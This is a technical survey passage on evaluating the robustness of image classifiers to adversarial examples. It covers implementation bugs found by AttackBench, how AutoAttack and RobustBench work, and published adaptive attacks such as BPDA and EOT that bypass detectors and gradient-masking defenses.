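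Across the benchmark, the best implementations came mostly from Adversarial Library, Foolbox or the inventors' own code. Versions from ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust ranked near the top less consistently. This ranking calls for some caution, since Rony is a joint first author of AttackBench, and he and his coauthors invented several of the highest-ranked attacks. Still, some Adversarial Library versions did badly. On the model in the table, its ℓ2 PGD scored 29.4, while the TorchAttacks version scored 94.9.

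A library's reputation is a poor guide to the quality of any one attack in it, and an implementation that works well in one norm may not work well in another. The FMN attack searches for the smallest adversarial change to an input, measured in any of several norms. On the same model, Foolbox's version and the original code both scored 98.7 in ℓ∞, but in ℓ2 Foolbox's version scored 48.0 and the original scored 96.4.

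The two largest gaps that Cinà and colleagues discuss concern APGD, Croce and Hein's self-tuning form of PGD. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, the original code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and ART's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced this to the number of random starting points. ART uses five by default, while the original uses one. When the attack keeps failing at a given ε, running it from five starting points leaves the search fewer passes for trying other values of ε.

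Restarts probably account for only part of this gap. ART's version used fewer than 1,200 passes per image on average, so it can't have reached the limit on every image. In ℓ∞ it scored 77.5% and the original scored 97.5%, a much smaller gap. The original's ℓ1 result also comes from a variant designed for that norm, while the results list ART's simply as APGD. An unsuitable update can be very slow in ℓ1, because the steepest step within an ℓ1 limit changes only one pixel value.

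On ImageNet, the original APGD was weaker than Adversarial Library's version, scoring 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞ compared with 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the two versions have different default losses. The original uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a model is very confident. Adversarial Library uses the difference of logits ratio, which does not change when a model multiplies all its logits by a constant.

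A weak loss is a plausible cause of the gap, but other results in the same study don't fit it well. On the five CIFAR-10 models, the two versions' ℓ∞ scores never differed by more than seven points. On ImageNet, the original code's ℓ1 variant scored 98%. The paper's list of top attacks also groups the two ℓ2 versions together at 95.9%, which contradicts the 36.2% in the text. Running both versions on ImageNet with the same loss would show how much of the gap comes from the loss.

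### Default settings and real bugs

Much of the variation in AttackBench comes from settings that are reasonable under other conditions. Five restarts handicap an attack that must search many values of ε in 2,000 passes. An evaluator with one ε to test and plenty of computing time would want restarts, because they can only increase the number of adversarial examples found. Computing separate gradients for two logits wastes computation, but a longer run can make up for it. A low score for either reason is grounds for not using the defaults on a small budget, but it does not show that the attack is wrong.

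The benchmark can also overstate how well an implementation works in ordinary use. The wrapper saves the best example an attack finds, and the benchmark scores that example even if the attack would have returned a worse final image. A user who runs the same code without the wrapper may get a higher robust accuracy.

If the gradient of the loss is zero, running the attack for longer may not help, so the choice of loss is a separate issue from the compute budget. Cross-entropy is a reasonable default that works on many models, but an evaluator who suspects masked gradients should try another loss before blaming the library.

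Some of the problems were plain coding errors or gaps. The extended paper lists five:

- The original code of the Brendel and Bethge attack crashes if its starting images do not all fool the model.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks crashes on a batch of images if one of the labels equals the number of classes.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes in ℓ1, because the code has no case for that norm.
- FMN in Foolbox crashes during the projection step in ℓ0, the norm that counts how many values have changed.
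- JSMA in ART has no untargeted version.

The first four stop the program and the fifth is a missing feature, so users will notice all five. They waste time but are unlikely to lead to a false number in a paper.

A silent failure is worse. In the detailed results, TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes when it received images in batches, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the adversarially trained model in the table above was 7.6%. The model's clean accuracy is 92.44%, so that 7.6% was the images the model misclassified without any attack. An evaluator who trusted the output would have reported a robust accuracy of about 92%.

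The same code worked when given one image at a time. Its average ℓ∞ score on CIFAR-10 was 98.5%, level with the original and with Adversarial Library. The fault must be in how the code handles batches, or in how the batched code interacts with the benchmark's wrapper.

The published score for this attack also doesn't match the formula, which should give 0 to an attack that never succeeds on a correctly classified image. In the detailed results, this attack scored 63.2 in ℓ∞, higher than Foolbox's DeepFool, which scored 59.7 and fooled the model on every image. The lower end of the ranking is therefore unreliable. A success rate far below 100% with no limit on ε, or a count of zero backward passes, is a better sign of broken code than the score.

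Foolbox 2.4.0 corrected the gradients of PyTorch models, which fixed DeepFool for batches of more than one image, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*. Results from earlier versions may be wrong even if the user made no mistakes. For this reason, the CleverHans instructions include a request for authors to report the exact release, the attack and every setting that affects it.

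Comparing versions of an attack helps to show whether a poor result comes from a bad implementation or a bad choice of attack. On the CIFAR-10 defense with masked gradients, three versions of FAB, including the original, all scored below 5 in ℓ∞, so the algorithm itself does badly on that model. If one version fails while the others succeed under the same settings, the fault is probably in that version's code.

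The follow-up paper *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) says that public libraries frequently contain rewritten attacks that nobody has validated against the original code, and urges practitioners to audit an implementation before using it. AttackBench does part of this auditing, but only for particular versions, nine image classifiers and untargeted attacks. An evaluator with a newer release or different settings still has to check the code.

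### A short validation routine

The check requires a model whose robust accuracy has already been established with several strong attacks. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group is a good choice for ℓ∞ attacks. Its clean accuracy is 87.14%, and Croce and Hein's set of attacks reduced its accuracy to 44.04% at ε = 8/255.

1. **Load the model and measure its clean accuracy.** If the result is not 87.14%, the images or their scaling are wrong, and nothing that follows will mean much.

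2. **Run the attack with the established norm and ε.** A sound single attack should leave the accuracy somewhat above 44.04%. A test on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three points either way, so use all 10,000 to detect smaller differences.

3. **Check the returned images with separate code.** Feed them to the model again, count the correct answers, and confirm that every pixel is valid and within ε of the original. Accuracy well below 44% most likely means that the attack broke one of these limits. It could also be a real improvement, since 44.04% is itself only an upper bound.

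4. **Change the batch size.** Attack the same hundred images singly and then together. Apart from small random differences, the results should agree. This test would have caught the TorchAttacks failure.

5. **Compare the attack with its inventors' code.** Set the loss, step size, number of steps and restarts to the same values in both, and count the forward and backward passes. Then compare the results image by image, because two versions can have the same accuracy while succeeding on different images.

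6. **Increase the number of steps until the accuracy stops falling.** If it is still falling at the default setting, that default is too low for a robustness claim, even if the code is correct.

Testing an implementation on one well-behaved model is not enough, because implementations that differ may score similarly on it. In AttackBench, five libraries' versions of ℓ∞ PGD scored between 94.6 and 97.9 on the adversarially trained model discussed above, but between 77.4 and 96.9 on the undefended network.

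A useful second test for an APGD implementation is to run it on the published CIFAR-10 model on which Croce and Hein found masked gradients. With the cross-entropy loss, a faithful copy should leave the model's accuracy near 80%, as theirs did, which is about twice the accuracy left by their full set of attacks. If the accuracy also stays near 80% with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the evaluator should suspect the new code before concluding anything about the model.

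## Running a standard set of attacks: AutoAttack and RobustBench

An evaluator who has a working defense and sound attack code must still choose which attacks to run, and with which loss, step size and number of steps. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with the same settings for every model, and the user supplies only the model, the images, the norm and ε. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

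Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD with different losses. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

### How APGD sets its step size

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with seven different step sizes on models trained with Mądry and colleagues' method and with TRADES. The loss stopped rising after a few steps, except with very small step sizes, which gave no better final results. A large number of steps is therefore poor evidence that an attack was strong.

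APGD begins with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. Its first step size is 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one edge of its permitted range to the other. It then reviews its progress at fixed moments. In AutoAttack's standard run of 100 steps, the reviews come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores for a while before it starts to refine. At each review it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

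- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

At the first review, if fewer than 17 of the first 22 steps raised the loss, APGD halves the step size from 2ε to ε. After any halving, it returns to the best point it has found and continues from there. Each update also uses momentum, adding three quarters of the new step to one quarter of the previous movement.

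The user can change only the total number of steps, which also determines when the reviews happen. In a run of 1,000 steps, the first review comes after step 220. The loss rises more slowly in a run this long than in a short one, but it ends higher.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It lost mainly on models with masked gradients, where PGD did best with a constant step of 2ε. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.84% under the most successful version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Replacing the cross-entropy loss as well lowered the average to 48.53%.

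### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Cross-entropy fails on very confident models, and its gradient shows why. Write zᵢ for the logit of class i, pᵢ for its probability and y for the correct class. The gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. When p_y is almost 1, every other probability is almost 0, and so is every term. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on the CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy had stayed near 80% under cross-entropy. They divided its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel value and PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

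An evaluator can't know in advance which divisor a model needs, so Croce and Hein proposed a loss that does not depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = − (z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here max zᵢ is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Suppose the picture shows a cat and the three highest logits are 10 for "cat", 7 for "dog" and 4 for "deer". The correct class leads by 3 and the denominator is 6, so the loss is −0.5. If the designer multiplies all the logits by 1,000, the lead becomes 3,000 and the denominator becomes 6,000, so the loss is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits. Neither change affects the loss for any picture, so the gradient stays the same and the attack takes the same steps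 as before.

Carlini and Wagner's loss is the lead alone, without a denominator. Like the ratio loss, it avoids the vanishing probabilities, but its size depends on the scale of the logits. On individual models, attacks using it left up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than attacks using the ratio loss, and never more than 5 points less.

The ratio loss counters only changes in the scale or offset of the logits. If a defense rounds its inputs so that small changes have no effect, the gradient is zero under any loss. The formula also requires at least three classes, so it does not apply to binary classifiers.

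AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss. For a target class t, it is

Targeted DLR = − (z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-ranked class. In that case, while the model still classifies the input correctly, the numerator would equal the original denominator. The loss would be constant at −1, so its gradient would be zero and would give the attack no direction for changing the input.

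APGD runs with this loss nine times, targeting each of the nine wrong labels with the highest logits on the original image, and the attack succeeds if any run does. This covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack left lower accuracy than five untargeted runs on 35 of 36 models. The largest gap was between 35.9% accuracy under the targeted attack and 48.4% under the untargeted one. Nine runs take more computation than five, which may explain a little of the advantage.

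### FAB and Square Attack

FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and AutoAttack counts the result as a success only if that change is within ε. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between two classes as flat and moves the picture towards it. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version that considers one wrong label at a time, again for nine labels.

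Croce and Hein included FAB partly because it had worked on some models with masked gradients. It does not work on all such models. For example, it got low scores on the masked defense in AttackBench.

Square Attack needs only the model's output scores. It changes the colors in a randomly placed square of the image, queries the model again, and keeps the change if the loss improves. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. Square Attack computes no gradients, so masked gradients do not affect it. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, however, it is much weaker than the gradient attacks. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group kept 53.1% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 44.3% under targeted APGD.

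### Running the attacks in sequence

AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images where all the previous ones failed. The instructions for RobustBench, the ranking that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack, give an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and only two of the attacks. The model classifies 46 of the images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy fools it on 19 of these, and APGD with the untargeted ratio loss fools it on one of the remaining 27. The robust accuracy is therefore 26 out of 50, or 52%. A simple PGD attack from Foolbox had left robust accuracy at 58% on the same images.

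The order of the attacks does not affect the result. Running every attack on every image, and counting an image as robust only if every attack failed, would give the same number but take longer. An image counted as robust has withstood 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries.

The demonstration also shows that small samples can mislead. The model's accuracy was 52% on the first 50 test images under two of AutoAttack's attacks, but 59.53% on all 10,000 under the full AutoAttack.

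### The 2020 re-evaluation of published defenses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, 43 trained against ℓ∞ changes and six against ℓ2 changes. The models came from recent papers, most of them published at leading machine learning and computer vision conferences. Croce and Hein used the original checkpoint when available and otherwise retrained the model with its authors' code. Some authors did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so the sample leaves out defenses that outsiders could not test.

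In 48 of the 49 cases, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. In the exception, AutoAttack gave 52.84%, while the original paper reported 52.81% using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computing. Some papers had measured accuracy on only part of the test set, so differences of about a point may be due to the choice of images.

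Five CIFAR-10 defenses show how differently the four attacks can perform. All figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Defense | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled images | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
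| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Jacobian regularization | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Feature scattering kept higher accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy than its paper had reported. An outsider who used only this attack, even with a well-chosen step size, would have confirmed the claim. The published accuracy was more than 13 points above that of the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but under the full set of attacks feature scattering was about seven points below it.

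Targeted APGD was the most reliable single attack. It reduced accuracy below the published figure on 45 models and was always less than 12 points behind the best attack on each model. That gap reached 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. On a typical adversarially trained network, such as the one in the first row of the table, the three other attacks add almost nothing to targeted APGD. They matter on unusual models, which an evaluator cannot identify beforehand.

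Croce and Hein also reported nine results for models with a random component, whose gradients can differ each time the attack computes them. For three of them, they averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and left out FAB, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can restore the correct label. The other six results come from three versions of one defense, each tested at two budgets. Randomness had little influence on that defense, so they attacked one version without averaging and tried the same altered images on the other two. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure in all nine cases, and by more than 10 points in seven. For one model, it was 9.9%, compared with the published 47.6%.

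### RobustBench and its rules

The re-evaluation gave a picture of the field at one moment. RobustBench extended it into a permanent ranking that researchers can join. Croce and colleagues fixed the budgets in advance, so nobody can pick an ε that suits a particular defense:

| Dataset | Norm | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 |

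In the ranking from around November 2020, Croce and colleagues added a note to models, such as TRADES, that had a slightly different budget. Other rankings cover common corruptions such as fog and blur, which involve no attacker.

Authors who want to enter a model must describe the method in a public paper and give the maintainers the checkpoint. They usually run the benchmark themselves and submit the result through a form on GitHub, and the maintainers then repeat the evaluation independently. Authors who don't want to publish their weights can send them privately, in which case the model appears in the ranking but not in the public collection. The maintainers may also list a model temporarily based on the authors' own AutoAttack result. They mark the entry "unverified" and reserve the right to remove it if they never receive the checkpoint.

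Each RobustBench entry lists the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any evaluation has found. It also shows whether the model was trained on extra data, since that gives a clear advantage.

RobustBench's public collection of checkpoints, the Model Zoo, makes defenses easier to re-run. Released models differ in small architectural details and in how they scale the input. RobustBench hides these differences behind a common PyTorch interface, so a user can download and load a model with two lines of code. Automatic tests compare each model's clean accuracy with the recorded value. In 2021 the collection held 39 CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ ranking. By May 2026 Croce and colleagues listed 76, including one undefended network for comparison.

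People who invent attacks also benefit. Many had tested new attacks only on the models from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES. On the Mądry model, the best and second-best attacks known in 2021 differed by only 0.03 points, so a small improvement could mean only that the new attack suited that network.

### Three kinds of defense that RobustBench excludes

A standard test is useful only if it works on every model in the benchmark. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude three kinds of defense that often make standard attacks fail without making the model robust.

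- Models whose gradients are mostly zero, for example because they round the input to a few levels. Gradient attacks learn nothing from such a model. Black-box attacks still work but are generally weaker, and replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation requires a decision for each defense.
- Models with random behavior. Averaging gradients often works, as it did in 2020, but Tramèr and colleagues found cases where it was not enough. The same image may also get different labels in different runs, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition.
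- Models that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. Computing a gradient through all the steps of that problem is very difficult or very expensive, and attacks on these defenses usually need losses written by hand.

The rule on randomness is a step back from the earlier paper, in which Croce and Hein concluded that AutoAttack was also suitable for randomized defenses. Their nine results supported the view that AutoAttack could expose overstated claims, but a ranking also needs small errors for every model because it puts them in order.

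### When AutoAttack overestimated a model

A model can satisfy all three rules and still make the standard attacks unreliable. Xiao and colleagues presented such a defense, k-Winners-Take-All, at ICLR in 2020. In each layer, their network keeps the k strongest signals and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which signals are strongest and make the output jump, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change.

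Xiao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. The individual attacks gave odd results. FAB did not fool the model on any image, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. Targeted APGD reduced it to 32.34%. Square Attack, usually the weakest of the four on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, reduced it to 20.44%. The average over the four attacks, a kind of figure that Carlini criticized DEEPSEC for reporting, would have been 43%.

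A black-box attacker should not do better than a white-box attacker, because it has less information. Carlini and colleagues had listed this pattern in their 2019 advice as a sign that an evaluation overstates robustness. Croce and colleagues followed up by running Square Attack, which was already in the standard set, from 30 random starting points instead of one. Accuracy fell to 7.4%, and 60% of the images that had passed the standard test were now misclassified.

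Because of this case, AutoAttack now warns the user when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the white-box attacks reached. On 10,000 test images, that means more than 20 images that only Square Attack, a black-box attack, could make the model misclassify. RobustBench marks such entries as potentially unreliable, and in 2021 the model of Xiao and colleagues was the only one marked this way. AutoAttack also warns the user if a model seems to break one of the three rules.

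The warning can be a false alarm, and it can also miss a flawed evaluation. On all nine MNIST models in the 2020 study, Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient attack. One of them was the certified network, whose accuracy under AutoAttack is close to its proven minimum, so the AutoAttack figure was nearly exact. But targeted APGD alone left this network's accuracy 0.92 points higher than the full set of attacks did, and that gap would probably have triggered the warning. More seriously, the warning depends on Square Attack succeeding, so a defense that stops both Square Attack and the gradient attacks ranks high with no warning.

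### Current standings and upkeep

In the spring of 2021, the best CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ ranking had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. By May 2026 it was eleventh in the Model Zoo, and the leading model, from a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, had 73.71%. The table compares the collection's best models from 2021 or earlier with the leaders in the most recent available copies of the lists. The lists come from Croce and colleagues and from a copy of their project page on Ecosyste.ms.

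| Ranking | Best model up to 2021 | Leading model | Date listed for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 66.56% | 73.71% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 82.32% | 84.97% | February 2023 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 36.88% | 42.66% | 2023 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 38.14% | 59.68% | December 2023 |

Larger networks account for part of the gain. The 66.56% model used a WideResNet-70-16. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* later reached 70.69% with the same network, the best result since then for that network, and the current leader is a larger WideResNet-94-16. On ImageNet, the leader uses a large transformer, while the best model of 2020 used a much smaller convolutional network.

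Robust models also lose less accuracy on unaltered images than they used to. In 2021 Croce and colleagues found that every highly robust CIFAR-10 model was noticeably less accurate on these images than a normal network. The current top model classifies 93.68% of them correctly, compared with 94.78% for the undefended network in the collection.

RobustBench seems to be updated less often than it was. The Ecosyste.ms index, which last checked the project around August 2025, dates the last code change to about March 2025. In May 2026, the Model Zoo's list of CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ included nothing from a paper later than 2024, and the latest item under "News" was from May 2022. The website's ranking is slightly longer than the Model Zoo, so it may include a newer entry. Still, the ranking is better evidence of the best methods in 2024 than in 2026. It remains useful for checking a claim, because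 the models, budgets and attacks have not changed.

That 2022 news item announced a correction to RobustBench's code. The maintainers had been resizing and cropping the corrupted ImageNet pictures, which were already the right size. Removing this step swapped the top two models in the ranking for corrupted images. The error did not affect the adversarial rankings, but it shows that a shared evaluation can give every user the same wrong result.

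### Objections to a fixed set of attacks

The attacks in AutoAttack are public and fixed, so researchers can run them repeatedly while developing a defense. A team that tries twenty variants and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack accuracy may have unintentionally selected the variant that most hinders these four attacks rather than the most robust one.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge the danger and invite anyone to submit a stronger evaluation, which then lowers the best known accuracy. This may have happened to MeanSparse, which a 2024 paper presents as a way to make an already trained network more robust. Six models with MeanSparse appear in the adversarial rankings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and each has a robust accuracy 0.3 to 2.1 points lower than a listed network of the same design without it. The inventors would hardly have promoted the method if it had lowered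 accuracy under AutoAttack, so the listed figures probably come from an additional, stronger attack.

This safeguard depends on volunteers. The earlier site robust-ml.org relied on them entirely, and they submitted too few evaluations to keep it up to date. In an older copy of the RobustBench ranking that Carlini reproduced in *Initial Query*, six consecutive entries each have the same value for AutoAttack and for the best known accuracy. A reader can't tell whether outsiders had tried and failed to find a lower value or nobody had tried.

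Another remedy is to vary the attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that searches for a set of attacks, using the components of AutoAttack as building blocks, instead of relying on four chosen by hand. But once that set becomes a published standard, inventors can tune their defenses to it too. Croce and colleagues say they would switch to a new standard attack if it consistently did better with a similar amount of computation.

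The exclusions also bias the ranking towards adversarial training. A randomized defense with a mathematical guarantee can be sound and still be ineligible. Croce and colleagues accept this but argue that a reliable ranking of some defenses is better than an unreliable ranking of all. They plan to lift the restrictions if dependable standard tests appear. Until then, a defense's absence from RobustBench is not evidence for or against it, and anyone evaluating an excluded defense has to write an adaptive attack.

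Lorenz and colleagues objected in 2021 that AutoAttack's perturbations are unrealistically strong and easy to detect. The objection about strength concerns the perturbation budget, ε, more than the attacks, because users can run AutoAttack with any ε. RobustBench took its value of 8/255 from earlier papers, which chose it so that people would still give the image its original label. If real attackers make smaller changes, RobustBench's ranking understates how well the models would do against them. A model claimed to be robust at 8/255 must still withstand changes of that size.

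Easy detection is not surprising, because in ℓ∞ APGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, which tends to push many pixels to the edge of their permitted range, and its loss does not reward changes that are hard to notice. But the models in the ranking have no detector, and the robustness claim about them is that they will still predict the correct label. Adding a detector creates a new defense. An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the loss and look for changes that fool both it and the classifier, so a high detection rate against unmodified AutoAttack does not establish that the combination is robust.

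The objection has more force for anyone using the ranking to choose a model for a real system. In such a system, an attack that a filter always catches may matter less than a weaker one that it misses, and RobustBench does not measure this. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result does not guarantee safety in practice. In an example of natural-looking changes from their instructions, an undefended network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%.

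## Writing an attack for one particular defense

An evaluator has to write a new attack for a defense that RobustBench excludes or a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The evaluator reads the paper and the code, guesses which part keeps gradient descent from working, and replaces that part, or the loss, with something easier to optimize. The evaluator uses the replacement only to find altered images, then tries those images on the original defense. If they fail, the evaluator makes another guess and tries again.

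### Detectors and the choice of loss

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) wrote attacks for ten particular detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. The inventors of seven detectors had not released their code, even when asked, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those seven.

Their first test used an attacker who does not know that the detector exists. Even against this attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their papers suggested. One detector, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger CW attack, the best copy they could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

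Next they gave the attacker full knowledge. If the detector was a second network, they merged it with the classifier. Write Z(x)ᵢ for the classifier's logit for class i, N for the number of classes, and D(x) for the detector's output, which is positive for a rejection. The merged classifier G has one extra class:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · max Z(x)ⱼ

Suppose the highest logit is 10, for "dog". If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 15 and wins, so the input is rejected. If D is −0.5, the extra class scores 5 and "dog" wins. A picture of a cat that G labels "dog" has therefore been misclassified without being detected, so the evaluator can attack both networks at once by running the ordinary CW attack on G. One detector caught 98% of the original CW examples on MNIST. The attack on G evaded it every time, and the average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

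The same method failed on a detector that runs the classifier many times, each time with different neurons switched off, and rejects a picture if the answers vary too much. When the attack used this variation in place of D, the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the scale of the variation, which depends on probabilities that can differ by orders of magnitude, so no single weight balanced it against the size of the change. They replaced G with a sum of ordinary CW losses over several copies of the network, each with a fixed set of neurons switched off, because a picture that fools all the copies in the same way produces little variation. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

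Fooling this detector on CIFAR-10 took changes about five times larger than usual, though they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner call it the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break. They set no fixed limit (ε) on the size of the change, and judged each detector by the average size of the change and whether a person could see it. "Broken" is therefore less strictly defined here than in audits that measure accuracy under a fixed ε.

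Some detectors relied only on a quirk of the data. One flagged images with unusual weight on the last principal components, the directions in which natural images vary least. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of real digits are almost always zero and attacks usually change them. But Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images on CIFAR-10.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

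In 2018, Athalye and colleagues audited defended classifiers rather than detectors. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defense's design, and gave a way to overcome each of its three causes.

The gradient shatters when a defense contains a step without a useful derivative. Suppose a function g rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier f sees the picture. A pixel of 107 becomes 112, and so does a pixel of 108, so the derivative is zero. But g(x) is always close to x, and the derivative of x with respect to itself is 1. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, uses that value instead. At a picture x̂,

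∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attack feeds the rounded pixel, 112, to the classifier, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the unrounded pixel, 107. If the gradient points downwards, a few steps take the pixel below 104, where it rounds to 96 and the classifier's input changes.

If the obstacle is a layer that does not resemble the identity, the evaluator chooses a smooth function close to that layer. The attack uses the real layer to compute the output and the smooth one only to compute the gradient. Thermometer encoding, one of the audited defenses, turns each pixel value x between 0 and 1 into a row of l digits:

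τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, otherwise 0

With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For the gradient, Athalye and colleagues used

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

which gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. The first six values rise as x rises, so gradient descent has a direction. Using the smooth function for the output as well made the attack many times less effective on this defense. The same shortcut was useless against PixelDefend, another defense in the audit.

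A random component causes a different problem, because the gradient describes only one draw of the randomness. The remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Let t be a random change that the defense makes to the picture. The attack follows the gradient of the average output, which equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

where t₁ to tₙ are fresh draws at every step. One ImageNet defense resizes each picture to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and places it at random in a frame of 331, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its inventors attacked a small fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. But EOT needs only a sample at each step. It reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the picture fooled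 the defense ten times out of ten.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defense runs a long loop before it classifies. Defense-GAN, for example, searches for the output of an image generator that best matches the input and classifies that output instead. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by writing x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, and searching over z. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which would defeat Defense-GAN if its search were perfect. In practice the search finds only approximate matches, and its errors made the attack fail. A second attack, with BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images, so Athalye and colleagues count this defense as only partly defeated.

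The table gives the audit's results. Mądry and colleagues measured the reported figure for adversarial training with 20-step PGD. A dash means that the audit's main text gives no accuracy from the original paper.

| Defense | Dataset | Reported | Re-measured | Complete code public at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | No |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | No |
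| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% | Yes |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | Yes |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% | No |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Yes |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | No |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | – | 55% | No |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% | Yes |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% | No |

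The only defenses whose claims held up are the two forms of adversarial training in the last rows. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made it less robust. The combined model, which was trained on examples made with a weak attack, kept 30% accuracy under BPDA, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The original paper's results included a warning sign, since examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, reduced it only to 80%.

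Athalye and colleagues rebuilt every defense, and their paper's main text does not say which experiments, if any, used the four sets of original code. Before attacking, they reproduced some published results, including the 80% reported for thermometer encoding. They also replaced some components, such as by using a different ImageNet network for the input transformations and a newer image model inside PixelDefend.

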